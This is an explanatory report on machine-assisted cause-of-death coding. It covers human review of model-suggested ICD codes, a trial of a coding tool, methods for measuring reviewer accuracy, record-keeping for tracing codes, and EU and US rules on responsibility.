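The Japanese candidates were doctors and trainers, so their low scores probably don't reflect a lack of medical knowledge. They had no Japanese version of the ACME decision tables, on which the answer key depended. Korean scores had also been lower in an earlier round without the tables. The answer key itself was open to dispute, since three certified coders had to stop marking the Korean papers until a committee group resolved questions about four cases.

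By mid-2008, 60 coders held certificates. Two years later the WHO-FIC Education Committee (2010) noted that the programme had "stalled". It needed more questions and more money, although any approved group could still offer the exam under the agreed protocol. At the WHO-FIC Education and Implementation Committee's *Midyear meeting* (2015), IFHIMA reported on an exam it had taken over for hospital coders, but nobody had decided whether IFHIMA would also run the mortality exam. It is unclear whether anyone has offered the mortality exam since.

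A certificate shows that a coder knew the rules and could apply them to a set of sample death certificates, but it is not a licence to practise. At the 2015 meeting, a participant noted that WHO does not issue certificates and that the committee could not because it was not a legal entity. Passing the exam does not create a legal duty to code correctly, which could only come from national law or the coder's employment. The exam also doesn't test whether a coder would notice a mistake in a code that a machine has already filled in.

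### Four forms of review

| Form of review | What the coder does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming | Accepts or changes a single suggested code | A plausible wrong code is easy to accept |
| Choosing | Picks from a short list or enters another code | The right code may not be on the list |
| Blind coding | Codes the certificate without seeing the suggestion | It saves no time |
| Settling | A second coder decides between two different codes | Two matching wrong codes never reach the second coder |

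Suppose a model misreads "lung metastases" on the breast cancer certificate and suggests C34.9, lung cancer. A coder who only has to confirm the code will see "lung" on the certificate and may accept it. If the screen lists both C34.9 and C50.9, the coder has a reason to compare them. A coder who works without seeing the suggestion would apply the selection rules and choose C50.9. The office would find the disagreement when it compared the two codes, and a second coder could settle it.

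Having a second coder settle disagreements can remove most errors if the machine and the first coder make different ones. Suppose each is wrong on 50 of 1,000 certificates and their errors are independent. Both would be wrong on 2 or 3 certificates, and about 95 with one right code and one wrong one would go to the second coder. In practice, the second coder would probably have more work, since the Dutch coders' agreement of 78% would mean about 220 disagreements per 1,000 certificates. Errors are also not fully independent, because an ambiguous abbreviation can mislead both the machine and the first coder.

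An office can combine these forms. The survey platform in Sierra Leone shows physicians GPT-4's suggestion only after they have given a first answer, so that answer is independent and they can still reconsider it.

### How the French coding team works

CépiDc's coders work at three levels. First-level coders know the standard rules and the main medical expressions, which is enough for most of the certificates they receive. Nosologists are experienced coders who handle complex cases and help expand the Iris dictionary. Experts, who know both coding and medicine, decide the rare or clinically difficult cases. For 2023, they also coded the sensitive deaths that Iris/MUSE had not coded.

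This arrangement works well when a coder recognises that a certificate is difficult. It gives less protection when a first-level coder is confident but wrong, because the coder has no reason to pass the certificate on.

The team handled about 104,000 certificates from 2023 and coded or changed about 95,000 of them. Its members therefore spend most of their time coding and relatively little confirming correct codes.

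The coding software makes it difficult to confirm a suggested code quickly. When coders check a certificate that the model has coded, they can see the suggested underlying cause and which model produced it, but not the other predicted codes. Boulet and colleagues attribute this to technical and functional constraints, and say that such checks are, in practice, manual coding. On the breast cancer certificate, the coder would see C50.9 but not the model's codes for the metastases, the effusion or the arrest, and would have to code those conditions again to check whether the rules lead to C50.9.

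Recoding a certificate takes longer than clicking "accept", but it may make coders less likely to accept a wrong code. Coders work interactively with Iris/MUSE, which can apply the selection rules to the codes they enter. If the model had suggested C34.9, the coder would see that the rules lead to C50.9 instead. Recoding also reveals errors elsewhere on the certificate. In the final checks for 2023, coders changed codes other than the underlying cause on 40% of certificates.

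However, a coder who has seen C34.9 on the screen might read an unclear phrase in a way that supports it. Iris/MUSE also has known faults that can affect assisted manual coding, so a code can be wrong even when the coder and the software agree. If CépiDc later shows coders all the model's codes, checks should become faster, but CépiDc would need to test whether coders then miss more errors.

### Do suggestions make coders faster or more accurate?

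The BLS experiments on workplace injuries do not answer this question, because the coders in them chose their codes without seeing the model's.

*Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, by Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, reports a trial of Easy-ICD, a tool that suggests five to seven codes for a hospital discharge summary. Between November 2023 and May 2024 they recruited 17 people in Norway and Sweden and obtained complete data from 15, most of whom had more than five years' experience. Each person coded ten long notes, averaging 307 words, and then ten short ones, averaging 166. Nine used the tool only for the short notes and six only for the long ones. A senior coder had recoded all 20 notes to provide the correct answers.

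| Notes | Result | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Median time | 270 seconds | 121.5 seconds |
| Long | Correct | 56 of 90 (62%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Short | Median time | 101.5 seconds | 119 seconds |
| Short | Correct | 36 of 60 (60%) | 63 of 90 (70%) |

Chomutare and colleagues estimate that the tool saved 123 seconds, or 46%, on long notes (95% confidence interval 81 to 164 seconds). On short notes, people with the tool were slightly slower, but this could be due to chance. Accuracy was higher with the tool for both lengths, by 4 and 10 percentage points, but neither difference was statistically significant.

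The time saving on long notes may be too high because reading a foreign language may have slowed the group without the tool. All the notes were in Swedish, and six of the nine people who coded the long notes without the tool were Norwegian, compared with one of the six who had it.

The short notes allow a rough correction because the groups swapped roles. People with the tool took 0.45 times as long as the others on long notes and 1.17 times as long on short ones. If one group is always slower by the same proportion, and the tool has the same proportional effect on both lengths, the group difference cancels out when the two ratios are multiplied:

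√(0.45 × 1.17) ≈ 0.73

That would be a saving of 27% instead of 46%. But the tool may help more with long notes, as Chomutare and colleagues expected. With only 15 people, the trial can't separate this explanation from a difference between the groups.

The trial also doesn't show whether people accepted wrong suggestions. Its software logged what participants did with each suggestion, but the published accuracy figures combine notes where the right code was on the list with notes where it was missing. Suggestions could have raised accuracy on the first kind and lowered it on the second. In technical tests, the tool's top five suggestions reached an F-measure of 0.88, so the right code was probably on the list for many of the notes that participants got wrong.

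Chomutare and colleagues also summarise a Taiwanese user study by Chen and colleagues (not the Chen team that tested GPT-5 on verbal autopsies). In this study, by contrast, coders using a BERT-based tool were hardly any faster, but their median F-measure rose from 0.832 to 0.922. Suggestions can therefore improve hospital coding, but whether they improve speed or quality may depend on the tool and the task.

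### How far hospital results apply to deaths

A coding tool would probably save less time on death certificates than it did in the Scandinavian trial. In 2016, French certificates that needed a coder had a median of eight words, about a twentieth of the length of the trial's short notes, so there is little reading time to save. Most of the work on a difficult certificate is interpreting the words and applying the selection rules.

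The trial's accuracy results are even harder to apply to cause-of-death coding. Easy-ICD covers only diseases of the digestive system, and its training data had 415 codes, while the French model can produce more than 6,000. Hospital coders also don't have to follow the rules for selecting an underlying cause of death, so the trial could not test whether suggestions lead coders to skip those rules.

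The participants were volunteers from more than 100 invited coders. Chomutare and colleagues suspect that the volunteers were unusually skilled, motivated and comfortable with new technology. Some coders worried that AI would take their jobs, which may have discouraged them from taking part. Coders who use a tool every day, under a deadline, may behave differently from volunteers in a single session of 40 to 60 minutes.

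A trial for death coding would need to use real rejected certificates, hide the suggestions on a random sample, and have experts settle the correct codes. It should report results separately for right and wrong suggestions.

### What review can catch

If 5% of suggested codes are wrong and reviewers notice and correct 60% of those, 2% remain wrong. Reviewers can also spoil correct codes by changing them to wrong ones. If e is the share of suggestions that are wrong, d the share of those that reviewers correct, and s the share of correct suggestions that they spoil:

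share still wrong = e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × s

With a spoiling rate of 1%, the result is 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 3%. The next table keeps the reviewers the same but varies the quality of the suggestions. The last row uses an error rate of 37%, which is the share of codes that coders would change on French certificates with low confidence scores, assuming that all of those codes are wrong.

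| Wrong suggestions per 1,000 | Corrected | Missed | Correct codes spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 370 | 222 | 148 | 6 | 154 |

In the first row, review makes the codes less accurate, because reviewers have only 10 errors to find and 990 correct codes that they could wrongly change. This is another argument for targeted manual coding, besides the time it saves. When 5% of suggestions are wrong, reviewers introduce more errors than they fix if they wrongly change more than about 3.2% of the correct codes. When 37% are wrong, that threshold rises to 35%.

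The calculation assumes the same catch rate in every row, but reviewers may pay less attention when nearly every code they see is right. It also assumes that a reviewer who notices an error always finds the right code. If reviewers replaced one in ten of the errors they noticed with another wrong code, 23 of the 50 wrong suggestions would still result in a wrong code, instead of 20.

The French estimates of what manual coding adds count every manually coded certificate as a match, so they do not account for errors that coders miss or correct codes that coders change to wrong ones. Some changes made during review may also be differences of judgement rather than corrections, since the Dutch test found that the same coder does not always give a certificate the same code.

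### Measuring the reviewers

One way to measure a catch rate is to plant errors. The office takes certificates whose codes an expert panel has already settled, replaces some of those codes with wrong ones and mixes them into the reviewers' normal work. If reviewers correct 60 of 100 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a standard error of:

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.05

The true rate is therefore probably between 50% and 70%. The office also needs to include certificates with correct codes. If reviewers wrongly change the codes on 10 of 1,000 such certificates, the spoiling rate is 1%.

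Planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones. Almost any coder would notice a prostate cancer code on a woman's certificate, so a test full of such errors would overstate how well reviewers catch the model's mistakes. Mistakes the model made in earlier audits would be more realistic. The errors also have to be rare, or reviewers will become suspicious and check more carefully. At one planted error per hundred certificates, 100 errors require 10,000 certificates, which is more than the 8,400 or so that CépiDc checked at the end of its 2023 campaign. The office then has to restore the correct codes before publication.

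Blind recoding shows how well reviewers handle the model's actual errors. Another coder codes a random sample of reviewed certificates without seeing the suggestion or the reviewer's code, and a senior coder settles any differences. The office can then count how many wrong suggestions the reviewers corrected and how many correct ones they replaced with wrong codes. This method needs a larger sample because, if 5% of suggestions are wrong, the office must recode 2,000 certificates to find about 100 errors.

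To test for over-reliance, the office could also hide the suggestion on a random half of the certificates. If coders gave the same code as the model on 82% of certificates when they couldn't see its suggestion and on 90% when they could, the 8-percentage-point difference would, apart from chance, be due to showing the suggestion. The suggestion could have prevented slips or led coders to accept wrong codes. Blind recoding of a sample from each half would show which half had more correct codes.

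Coders who have seen a model's suggestion may agree with it more often, so measuring the model against their codes could make it look more accurate than it is. Coders should therefore always code audit samples without seeing the model's suggestions. CépiDc planned to add "Gold" coding to its test set in 2026, which could provide a better standard than ordinary production codes if the coders work independently of the model.

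Routine quality checks are useful but narrower in scope. Vital Strategies' *Quality Assurance and Improvement Framework Cause of Death Classification* recommends them for both ICD coding and certification. WHO's *Cause of death* offers CoDEdit, a program that checks whether coded data are plausible and gives feedback to coders. Such a check can find a code that conflicts with the person's age or sex, but it would not normally flag lung cancer in a 55-year-old woman, even if the certificate named breast cancer.

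An office can measure its reviewers' work only if it keeps both the suggested code and the final one. *Automated mortality coding for improved health policy in the Philippines* reports that coders there correct a rejected certificate and enter it into Iris again, which deletes the error log. Nobody can then use the log to study what the coders corrected.

### Keeping skills when only hard cases remain

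Automation changes how people learn mortality coding. Nunn describes a scheme from 2004 with four levels of coder. Entry-level coders worked under supervision on legible certificates with conventional wording and all the necessary information. Software now codes most certificates of this kind, so a new coder has to start closer to the intermediate level, on certificates with unclear sequences and imprecise terms.

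According to the Philippine study, one advantage of Iris is that it lets coders concentrate on difficult cases. This is a better use of experienced coders' time, but beginners may need to code many ordinary certificates to learn what a normal causal chain looks like. Constantly seeing doubtful codes could also lead experienced coders to expect errors and change correct codes. An office could check for this by repeating the blind recoding every year and comparing the spoiling rates.

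France's random draws help somewhat, because they give coders certificates that no model has selected as difficult. CépiDc also planned to make coding in pairs routine in 2026 and to encourage mentoring. Working in pairs is useful for teaching and for agreeing on how to apply the rules, but it can't replace blind recoding, because two people who discuss a certificate don't code it independently.

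Experienced coders will have to relearn part of their work when they move to ICD-11. CépiDc planned to train its team in 2026 so that coders could manually code at least a sample of that year's deaths in both ICD-11 and the current classification in 2027. The CDC Foundation had developed a curriculum for ICD-11 coders that was close to release in July 2024, according to ESCAP's *ICD-11 Training Curriculum for ICD-11 Morbidity & Mortality Coders* (2024).

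France's random draws still leave out the certificates that Iris/MUSE accepts, which are the easiest. CépiDc could give its coders a random 1% of these to code without seeing the software's codes. For 2023 that would have been about 4,000 certificates, or 4% more manual coding. New coders would get practice on ordinary deaths, and CépiDc would get an estimate of how often Iris/MUSE is wrong.

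## Records that let an office trace a code

When software, models and people all assign codes, the code alone does not show where it came from. In the French data for 2023, R99 (unknown cause) can mean that the certifier wrote nothing useful or that the certificate never arrived. Boulet and colleagues found that 42% of the deaths coded R99 had no certificate. CépiDc can identify them because it enters "no certificate" in the text field, but tracing other codes requires a longer record.

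### A sample record

The record below is invented, but it uses the software versions and dates of the French campaign for 2023. In this version of the breast cancer certificate, the certifier has written "CA br" on the last line. "Br" could stand for breast or bronchus.

| What the office keeps | Entry |
|---|---|
| Certificate | Number 4127, electronic, woman aged 55 |
| Certifier's text | Cardiorespiratory arrest / pleural effusion / lung mets / CA br |
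| Standardised text | Cardiorespiratory arrest / pleural effusion / lung metastases / cancer br |
| Rule-based system | Iris 5.8.1, MUSE 2.9, 2023 dictionary: rejected, no entry for "cancer br" |
| Model | Version of May 2024, with its vocabulary and settings |
| Proposals | C34.9 (lung cancer), probability 0.51; C50.9 (breast cancer), 0.44 |
| Confidence score | 0.48 |
| Route | Random draw; the coder could not see the suggested code |
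| Coder's decision | C50.9, coder 12, 14 October 2024 |
| Reason | Read "br" as breast because of the lung metastases; nosologist agreed |
| Release | C50.9, marked as manual, in the file of 30 July 2025 |

If CépiDc later learned that this certifier used "br" for bronchus, it could find all the certificates with the same phrase and recode them. If only C50.9 were on file, nobody could separate these deaths from the other breast cancer deaths.

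The office needs to keep the certifier's original text as well as the standardised version because standardising can remove information. One of the French rules replaces "ou" ("or") with a comma, so the standardised text no longer shows that the certifier was unsure. Iris then codes most such certificates correctly, but the rule can cause errors when the certifier mentions a violent death. For 2023, the coding team checked 194 certificates with such a mention next to "ou" and changed the underlying cause on 60% of them.

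The text stored as the original may be a transcription. When the contractor's staff type in paper certificates, they correct spelling and leave out articles. They apply the same rules to electronic certificates that Iris/MUSE has rejected. For some deaths, the Paris forensic institute sends CépiDc an ICD-10 code directly, so there is no text to keep, and the record has to show that the code came from the institute.

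The record should include the model's vocabulary, which is the list of words and the numbers that represent them in the neural network. The French programs save this list in a file. If "cancer" were number 12 in one version and 15 in the next, a network used with the wrong list would process "cancer" as a different word.

An office may also use several versions of a model on the same certificate. For deaths in 2023, CépiDc used the network trained in May 2024 to choose which certificates went to its coders, and a version retrained in March 2025 to code the rest. Researchers receive the confidence score that CépiDc uses to choose certificates. That score may therefore apply to the older version's suggestion rather than the final code, but the published description of the data doesn't make this clear.

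Published documentation cannot replace an archived copy. The production report for 2023 prints much of the network's program, but some details conflict. The list of settings gives 100 passes through the training data, while the program gives 62. The main text gives the input vocabulary as 206,852 entries, while a programmer's comment gives 150,037. The comment may be left over from an earlier run, but an outsider could not tell which settings produced the codes for 2023.

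### What existing systems keep

Iris and DORIS give the most detail on how they selected the underlying cause. *Linking death registration and survey data* notes that Iris gives a written explanation of how it applied WHO's coding guidelines. The Irish team also named the version of Iris it used, 5.4.0, which anyone repeating the work would need to know. DORIS reports the rules that led to its result and grades how well each phrase matched a code.

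Countries can also build DORIS into their own systems through a web connection. WHO's *From Medical Certification of Cause of Death to Statistics* (2026) announces a talk on this. An office that does this should save each result with the version of DORIS that produced it, because the same certificate could give a different result after an update.

Much less is public about MedCoder. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) says in the program's inventory entry that it standardises the text, then outputs codes and rejected certificates. The entry does not mention confidence scores, model versions or a log of coders' changes. NCHS may well keep all of these, since it developed MedCoder itself, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

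France gives approved researchers a variable for the coding mode of each death from 2018 onwards:

| Value | How the death was coded |
|---|---|
| 1 | Automatically by Iris/MUSE |
| 2 | Manually |
| 3 to 6 | By one of two networks, with or without Iris/MUSE (older values) |
| 7 | By the AI method, with Iris/MUSE |
| 8 | By the AI method alone |

For deaths in 2023, CépiDc added a field that records the versions of Iris and MUSE or, if a model coded the death, the model and the proposal chosen. The published data dictionary mislabels this field "confidence score", so two fields have that name.

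The second model's choice is worth keeping because it can indicate that the proposed codes may all be wrong. In a test on 381,292 certificates, this model predicted that all four proposed codes were wrong for 4,436 of them. None of the proposals matched the coders' code on 32,162 certificates, so the model missed most of these cases, but a researcher could treat the ones it flagged with caution.

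The coding mode does not show whether anyone reviewed a code, because it stays the same if a check changes nothing. For 2023, coders checked about 1,200 of the model's certificates without changing the underlying cause. Unless they changed another code, these certificates have the same coding mode as those nobody checked. The value "manual" also does not distinguish certificates drawn at random from those chosen because the model was unsure.

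The variable describes the whole certificate, and the matching fields for individual conditions are empty. If the model coded the death, researchers get each line of text undivided, so for a line such as "cerebral infarction and liver metastases", they have to work out which words go with which code.

Researchers can use the variable to test whether their results depend on the model's codes. Simply dropping the deaths the model coded would be a mistake, because it codes only certificates that Iris/MUSE rejected, which tend to be longer and more complicated. Comparing results with and without these deaths is safer if the researcher also allows for differences in the causes of death.

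### What CépiDc was still building in 2026

CépiDc had used a neural network for six years of deaths by the time it published its work programme for 2026 that March. The method was by then well tested, but running it still required many manual steps, which CépiDc considered a weakness. It described its monitoring of production as "artisanale", or done by hand. Several planned improvements would make codes easier to trace:

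| Planned work | Timetable for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Store the standardised text in the database | Specification by mid-year, development and testing in the third quarter |
| Write a procedure for returning to an earlier model | Second quarter |
| Set up formal validation of new models, with a test set, criteria and a committee | No date |
| Put all programs under version control | Public programs in the third quarter |
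| Find the best way to archive models and training data | No date |
| Study whether to bring all software logs together | Second and third quarters |

No public report seems to show which of these plans CépiDc has completed. It may already have been doing some of this before it made the plans. For example, it must have kept the network from May 2024, because it used that network months later to choose certificates for the 2023 campaign. But a written procedure still matters, because staff may need to find old files after the person who knows where they are has left.

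Returning to an earlier model requires restoring the parts that were used with it. The second model learned from the proposals of a particular network, and the confidence score formula was fitted to the predictions of a particular version. If CépiDc restored an old network but kept the newer second model, it would be using an untested combination. An archive therefore needs to keep the parts together, along with the test results that justified their use.

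Version control records each change to a program, who made it and when. CépiDc planned a private repository for its production programs and a public one for the programs that reproduce its published tables. Outsiders could then check how CépiDc turned codes into totals, but not how it assigned the codes.

CépiDc has also decided to update the Iris dictionary every three to five years instead of every year, to avoid artificial changes in the statistics. This also makes codes easier to trace. CépiDc left the dictionary unchanged for 2025 deaths, so if Iris coded a phrase differently than it did for 2024 deaths, that would point to something other than the dictionary, such as new software.

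### Tracing, explaining and proving a code right

The sample record shows that C50.9 came from a coder's reading of "br". It also includes the coder's reason, so the office can judge the decision, but it does not prove that the reading was right. Someone would have to ask the certifier to check the reading, and examine the medical records to check the certifier's diagnosis.

The record shows less about the model's suggestion. It contains the text the network received and the probabilities it produced, but not why "br" led to C34.9. Iris/MUSE can explain only the next step, selecting lung cancer as the underlying cause from the network's list of codes. Most French certificates that the model codes probably have such a partial explanation, because the second model chose the Iris/MUSE proposal on 90% of the test certificates. A language model could also write a reason for the first step, but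 that reason might not describe how it chose the code.

Tracing a code lets an office find out whether an error came from the dictionary, the model or a coder, and then look for other certificates with the same problem. An office can't tell whether a code is correct from whether its record is complete.

### Confidentiality, storage and outside suppliers

The medical part of a French death certificate omits the person's name, which protects confidentiality but makes it hard to trace their code. CépiDc and Insee, the national statistics institute, have to match their records on details such as sex and the dates and places of birth and death. Different people enter these details, and the entries do not always agree. After matching the 2023 records, CépiDc removed 12,783 medical parts, mostly duplicates. An office needs to note which copy it kept, because two certificates for the same death may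 give different causes.

A detailed record is sensitive because the certifier's words, the date of death and the name of a small town could be enough to identify someone. The office can limit access to the full record and identify coders by number, as in the sample. It can publish the coding mode and software version, since these reveal little about the person who died. How long it must keep the rest of the record depends partly on the law.

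Storage space is a minor cost. If each record took up 10 kilobytes, a year of French deaths would need about 6.4 gigabytes:

640,000 × 10 kB = 6.4 GB

The network has 142 million adjustable numbers. At four bytes each, one copy would take up less than 0.6 gigabytes, so an office could easily keep every version.

Keeping an old model working is harder, because the model needs compatible software and a suitable computer. The warranty on CépiDc's AI machines ends in 2027, and CépiDc planned to study a move to Inserm's cloud service, which would include regular automatic backups. Even with the right files, a new machine may round numbers slightly differently, which could change the code chosen when two codes have almost the same probability.

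An office that uses an outside supplier's model over the internet does not have the model's files, so it can never run the model again if the supplier withdraws it. A contract could require advance notice of a withdrawal or a copy of the model, but a supplier may refuse to provide a copy. France and the United States avoid this problem by using models they developed themselves, and Portugal runs an open model on local servers.

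Saving every proposal when the model makes it is the best protection in all these cases. The office can then see that the model suggested C34.9 with a probability of 0.51, even if it can no longer run the model. The office would need the model only to test what code it would have suggested for different text.

Provisional codes used in early estimates also need to be kept. Drees based its first figures for 2025 partly on provisional codes from the AI method, before coders had finished their work. A death may therefore have one code in the June 2026 estimates and another in the final data. If CépiDc overwrites the provisional code, nobody will be able to explain the difference for that death.

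### Marking codes that a model assigned

CépiDc marks certificates coded by the network, and without those marks it could not keep these certificates out of its training data. The network coded about 855,000 certificates for the deaths of 2018, 2019 and 2021 to 2023. If CépiDc added them to the 5.9 million certificates in its latest training set, they would make up about one in eight of the combined total.

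Unmarked codes would cause particular trouble after a rule change. Since 2023, French coders have assigned accidents involving electric scooters to V29, a code for motorcycle riders. Suppose Iris/MUSE rejects 100 such certificates a year. Coders handle 20 and use V29, while the model gives the other 80 the old code. If the office trains the next model only on the coders' certificates, all 20 new examples follow the new rule. If it cannot tell the two groups apart and trains on all 100, 80 of them follow the old rule, and the next model is likely to repeat the error.

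Unmarked codes also make tests look too good. Suppose a model agrees with coders on 82% of certificates, but a fifth of the test set contains codes that the same model assigned earlier. It will agree with itself on those, so the office will measure:

0.8 × 82% + 0.2 × 100% = 85.6%

The model would seem to have improved by almost four percentage points when nothing had changed.

Labeling a code "manual" may not be enough to show how it was assigned. CépiDc's calendar lists its targeted manual coding as checks of certificates the model had already coded, and coders making such checks can see the suggested underlying cause. Most of these certificates then go into the training data. The coders' codes are still valuable, especially where they corrected the model, but they are not fully independent of it. If the office separately marked certificates coded without a visible suggestion, it could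 measure how codes assigned with and without one differ.

Some offices may want to use machine-assigned codes for training, for example when converting old data to a new classification. The Regional Statistics Conference's *From Text to Code* (2026), a session on Insee's work, included a talk on using language models to relabel data. This can be reasonable if the office marks the new labels, keeps the old ones and tests the result on codes that people assigned.

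If an office does not record whether a coder or software assigned each code, it cannot easily add that information later. CépiDc can distinguish manual from automatic coding only from 2016 onwards, so it trains its second model on certificates from that year or later. Its main network is also trained on 2.8 million certificates from 2011 to 2015, which make up 47% of its training set. CépiDc can no longer tell which codes on those certificates came from a coder and which came from the Iris software.

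## Who is responsible for a machine-suggested code

A complete record can show that a model suggested C50.9 and that the office published it without a coder looking at it. If the code is wrong, the office and its head are responsible under the rules on official statistics. The rules on AI add little, because neither the EU nor the United States appears to treat the coding of deaths for statistics as a high-risk use. None of these rules makes an individual coder responsible for a code.

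### The rules on official statistics

Five texts matter most. The UN General Assembly endorsed the *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* in 2014 as a standard for all countries. The 2017 version of the *European Statistics Code of Practice* covers Eurostat and national authorities such as CépiDc. Commission Regulation (EU) No 328/2011 sets out the cause-of-death data that member states must send to Eurostat. The UK has its own *Code of Practice for Statistics*. *A Quality Framework for Statistical Algorithms* (Yung and colleagues, 2022) is a voluntary guide that came from a machine-learning project at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE).

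| Text | Duties of the office | Duties of an individual coder |
|---|---|---|
| UN principles | Choose methods on professional and scientific grounds, and publish information about them | None specific to coding |
| European code | Monitor its processes, measure and document errors, and correct published errors as soon as possible | Sign a confidentiality commitment |
| Regulation 328/2011 | Send data within 24 months, with information on the ICD version, automated coding and the selection of the underlying cause | None |
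| UK code | Use sound methods, explain the limits of the figures and correct errors openly | None specific to coding |
| UNECE framework | Judge an algorithm on accuracy, explainability, reproducibility, timeliness and cost-effectiveness | None |

The European code gives the heads of statistical authorities sole responsibility for methods and for the content and timing of releases. The UK code gives similar authority to an organisation's chief statistician or head of profession. A head of statistics can ask specialists to build and test a model, but the head still decides whether to use it. A coder's duty to code carefully comes from the employer's instructions and the employment contract.

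Regulation 328/2011 dates from a time when automated coding meant software such as Iris. It does not forbid machine learning, require a person to check each code, or set a minimum accuracy. A country can therefore send Eurostat codes that a model assigned, as France does, provided it explains its method.

The UNECE framework deals with machine learning most directly, but it has no pass mark, and its five criteria can conflict. For example, Iris/MUSE is easier to explain than a neural network, but it leaves more than a third of French certificates uncoded. The statistical office decides between them and can use the framework to justify its decision.

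Statistical regulators mostly enforce these standards through reputation. The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation can remove a statistic's accredited status, and the French Official Statistics Authority can refuse its quality label, but neither body recodes death certificates.

### The EU AI Act

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III. That list covers areas such as policing, migration, education and employment.

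The closest entries in the Act's list of high-risk uses, in the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, concern access to essential services. They cover systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for benefits or healthcare, and systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Coding a death for national statistics does neither, so the French network is probably not high-risk, though this is an interpretation of the list and not an official ruling. In May 2026 the European Commission consulted on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which cover how to apply the categories. Iris/MUSE should fall outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

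The answer could change if someone used the same model for another purpose. If a benefits agency ran it on certificates to decide which widows qualified for an industrial-disease pension, that use would be much closer to the entry on benefits. The organisation that built the system would then need to manage its risks, document it and design it so that people could oversee it. The agency would have to assign the oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Both sets of duties fall on organisations, even though individuals would carry out the oversight.

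Those duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026. The date for Annex III systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Slovenian regulator, AKOS, gives the same date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, with some other high-risk rules following in 2028. The EU postponed the duties because technical standards and national supervision were not ready in time, according to the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

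One duty already applies to systems that are not high-risk, and it again falls on the employer. The Act originally required organisations that provide or use AI to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". As amended, it requires them to take measures to support the development of that literacy. An office that codes deaths could sensibly teach its coders which causes the model tends to get wrong.

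CépiDc planned to bring its AI work into line with European and Inserm rules in 2026, wherever it did not already comply. It was also considering whether to send the model's unfinished predictions to health-surveillance teams. Surveillance does not obviously match anything on the high-risk list either, but those teams would receive codes before coders had corrected the weakest ones. An office should therefore reconsider a model's risk classification whenever it puts the model to a new use.

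### The American memorandum

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which the White House budget office issued on 3 April 2025. It defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to services, or health and safety. A system that meets this definition is high-impact with or without human oversight.

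The requirements apply only to the AI component of an information system, and the definition of AI excludes systems that follow only human-defined rules. The requirements therefore cover MedCoder's machine-learning model but not the rule-based ACME.

The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. In healthcare these include diagnosis, treatment and the allocation of care under public insurance, but not statistics. Under the previous rules, the National Center for Health Statistics rated MedCoder as neither rights-impacting nor safety-impacting. The health department (HHS) has not labeled it high-impact under the new rules either. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* reports that only two of nearly 450 uses in the department's 2025 inventory have that label. Both are identity-checking tools that have not yet been deployed.

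Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that HHS may be using the words "a principal basis" to avoid the safeguards. His criticism mainly concerned systems that process information about migrant children, where an error can harm a particular child. It applies less strongly to MedCoder, because a single code rarely determines an outcome. But if a government distributed money for overdose treatment according to recorded deaths, MedCoder's codes would help determine who received it, and one could reasonably argue that this use was high-impact.

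If MedCoder were labelled high-impact, the agency would have to test it before deployment, monitor it, train its operators and arrange suitable human oversight. It would also have to write an impact assessment, have someone who did not help develop the system review it, and obtain a signature from the person who accepts the risk. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all this for any high-impact system or stop using it. Vought encourages agencies to give the decision to officials who are accountable for the result of the work. For MedCoder, that would suggest a manager in mortality statistics rather than a coder.

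Without the label, nobody has to sign to accept the risks of using MedCoder. Its inventory entry records an "authority to operate" for the wider vital statistics system, but this approves an information system, which under the memorandum is separate from accepting the risks of an AI use. The entry names no official who is responsible for MedCoder's codes.

### A named coder approves every code

The law leaves offices free to organise sign-off in several ways. The most demanding is to have a named coder approve every code a model suggests. The coder would have read each certificate and could explain the code to a researcher or a court. A coder may also notice a strange certificate that a table of error rates would not reveal. France already assigns people to the deaths where a single mistake matters most, such as those of mothers and young children, so this approach would extend an existing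 practice.

If French coders had been required to approve every certificate the model coded for the deaths of 2023, they would have had 2.3 times as many to handle. They handled about 104,000 and the model coded another 133,000, for a total of about 237,000. The manual work took about ten months, from mid-July 2024 to mid-May 2025. At the same pace, the additional certificates would have taken nearly 13 more months, and the figures would have missed the EU deadline at the end of 2025 by about six months. This estimate is rough because the team was also finishing the certificates for the deaths of 2022 for part of that time.

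Applying the proposal consistently would take even more work. Iris/MUSE also suggests codes, and some of them are wrong. If a person had to approve its codes too, coders would have to read all 627,000 certificates, six times as many as they handled.

Coders would probably have agreed with about 115,000 of the model's 133,000 codes, so most approvals would have changed nothing. Coders could work faster by approving codes without recoding the certificates. At one minute each, 133,000 approvals would take about 2,200 hours. But approval only improves the data if coders notice the wrong codes, and nobody has measured how often they do on death certificates.

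In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on government technology, examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. He argues that people often cannot provide the required oversight, and that the policies then make matters worse because an agency can defend a faulty tool by pointing to the person who supervises it. Green would require agencies to show that an algorithm suits the task and that the proposed oversight works, and to submit this evidence to public review before they adopt the algorithm.

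Green's argument implies that death-coding offices should not treat a coder's approval as proof that a model is good enough. An office could justify keeping a model that misses a third of pregnancy deaths by saying that "a coder checks every code", even though a coder who is shown a wrong code may accept it.

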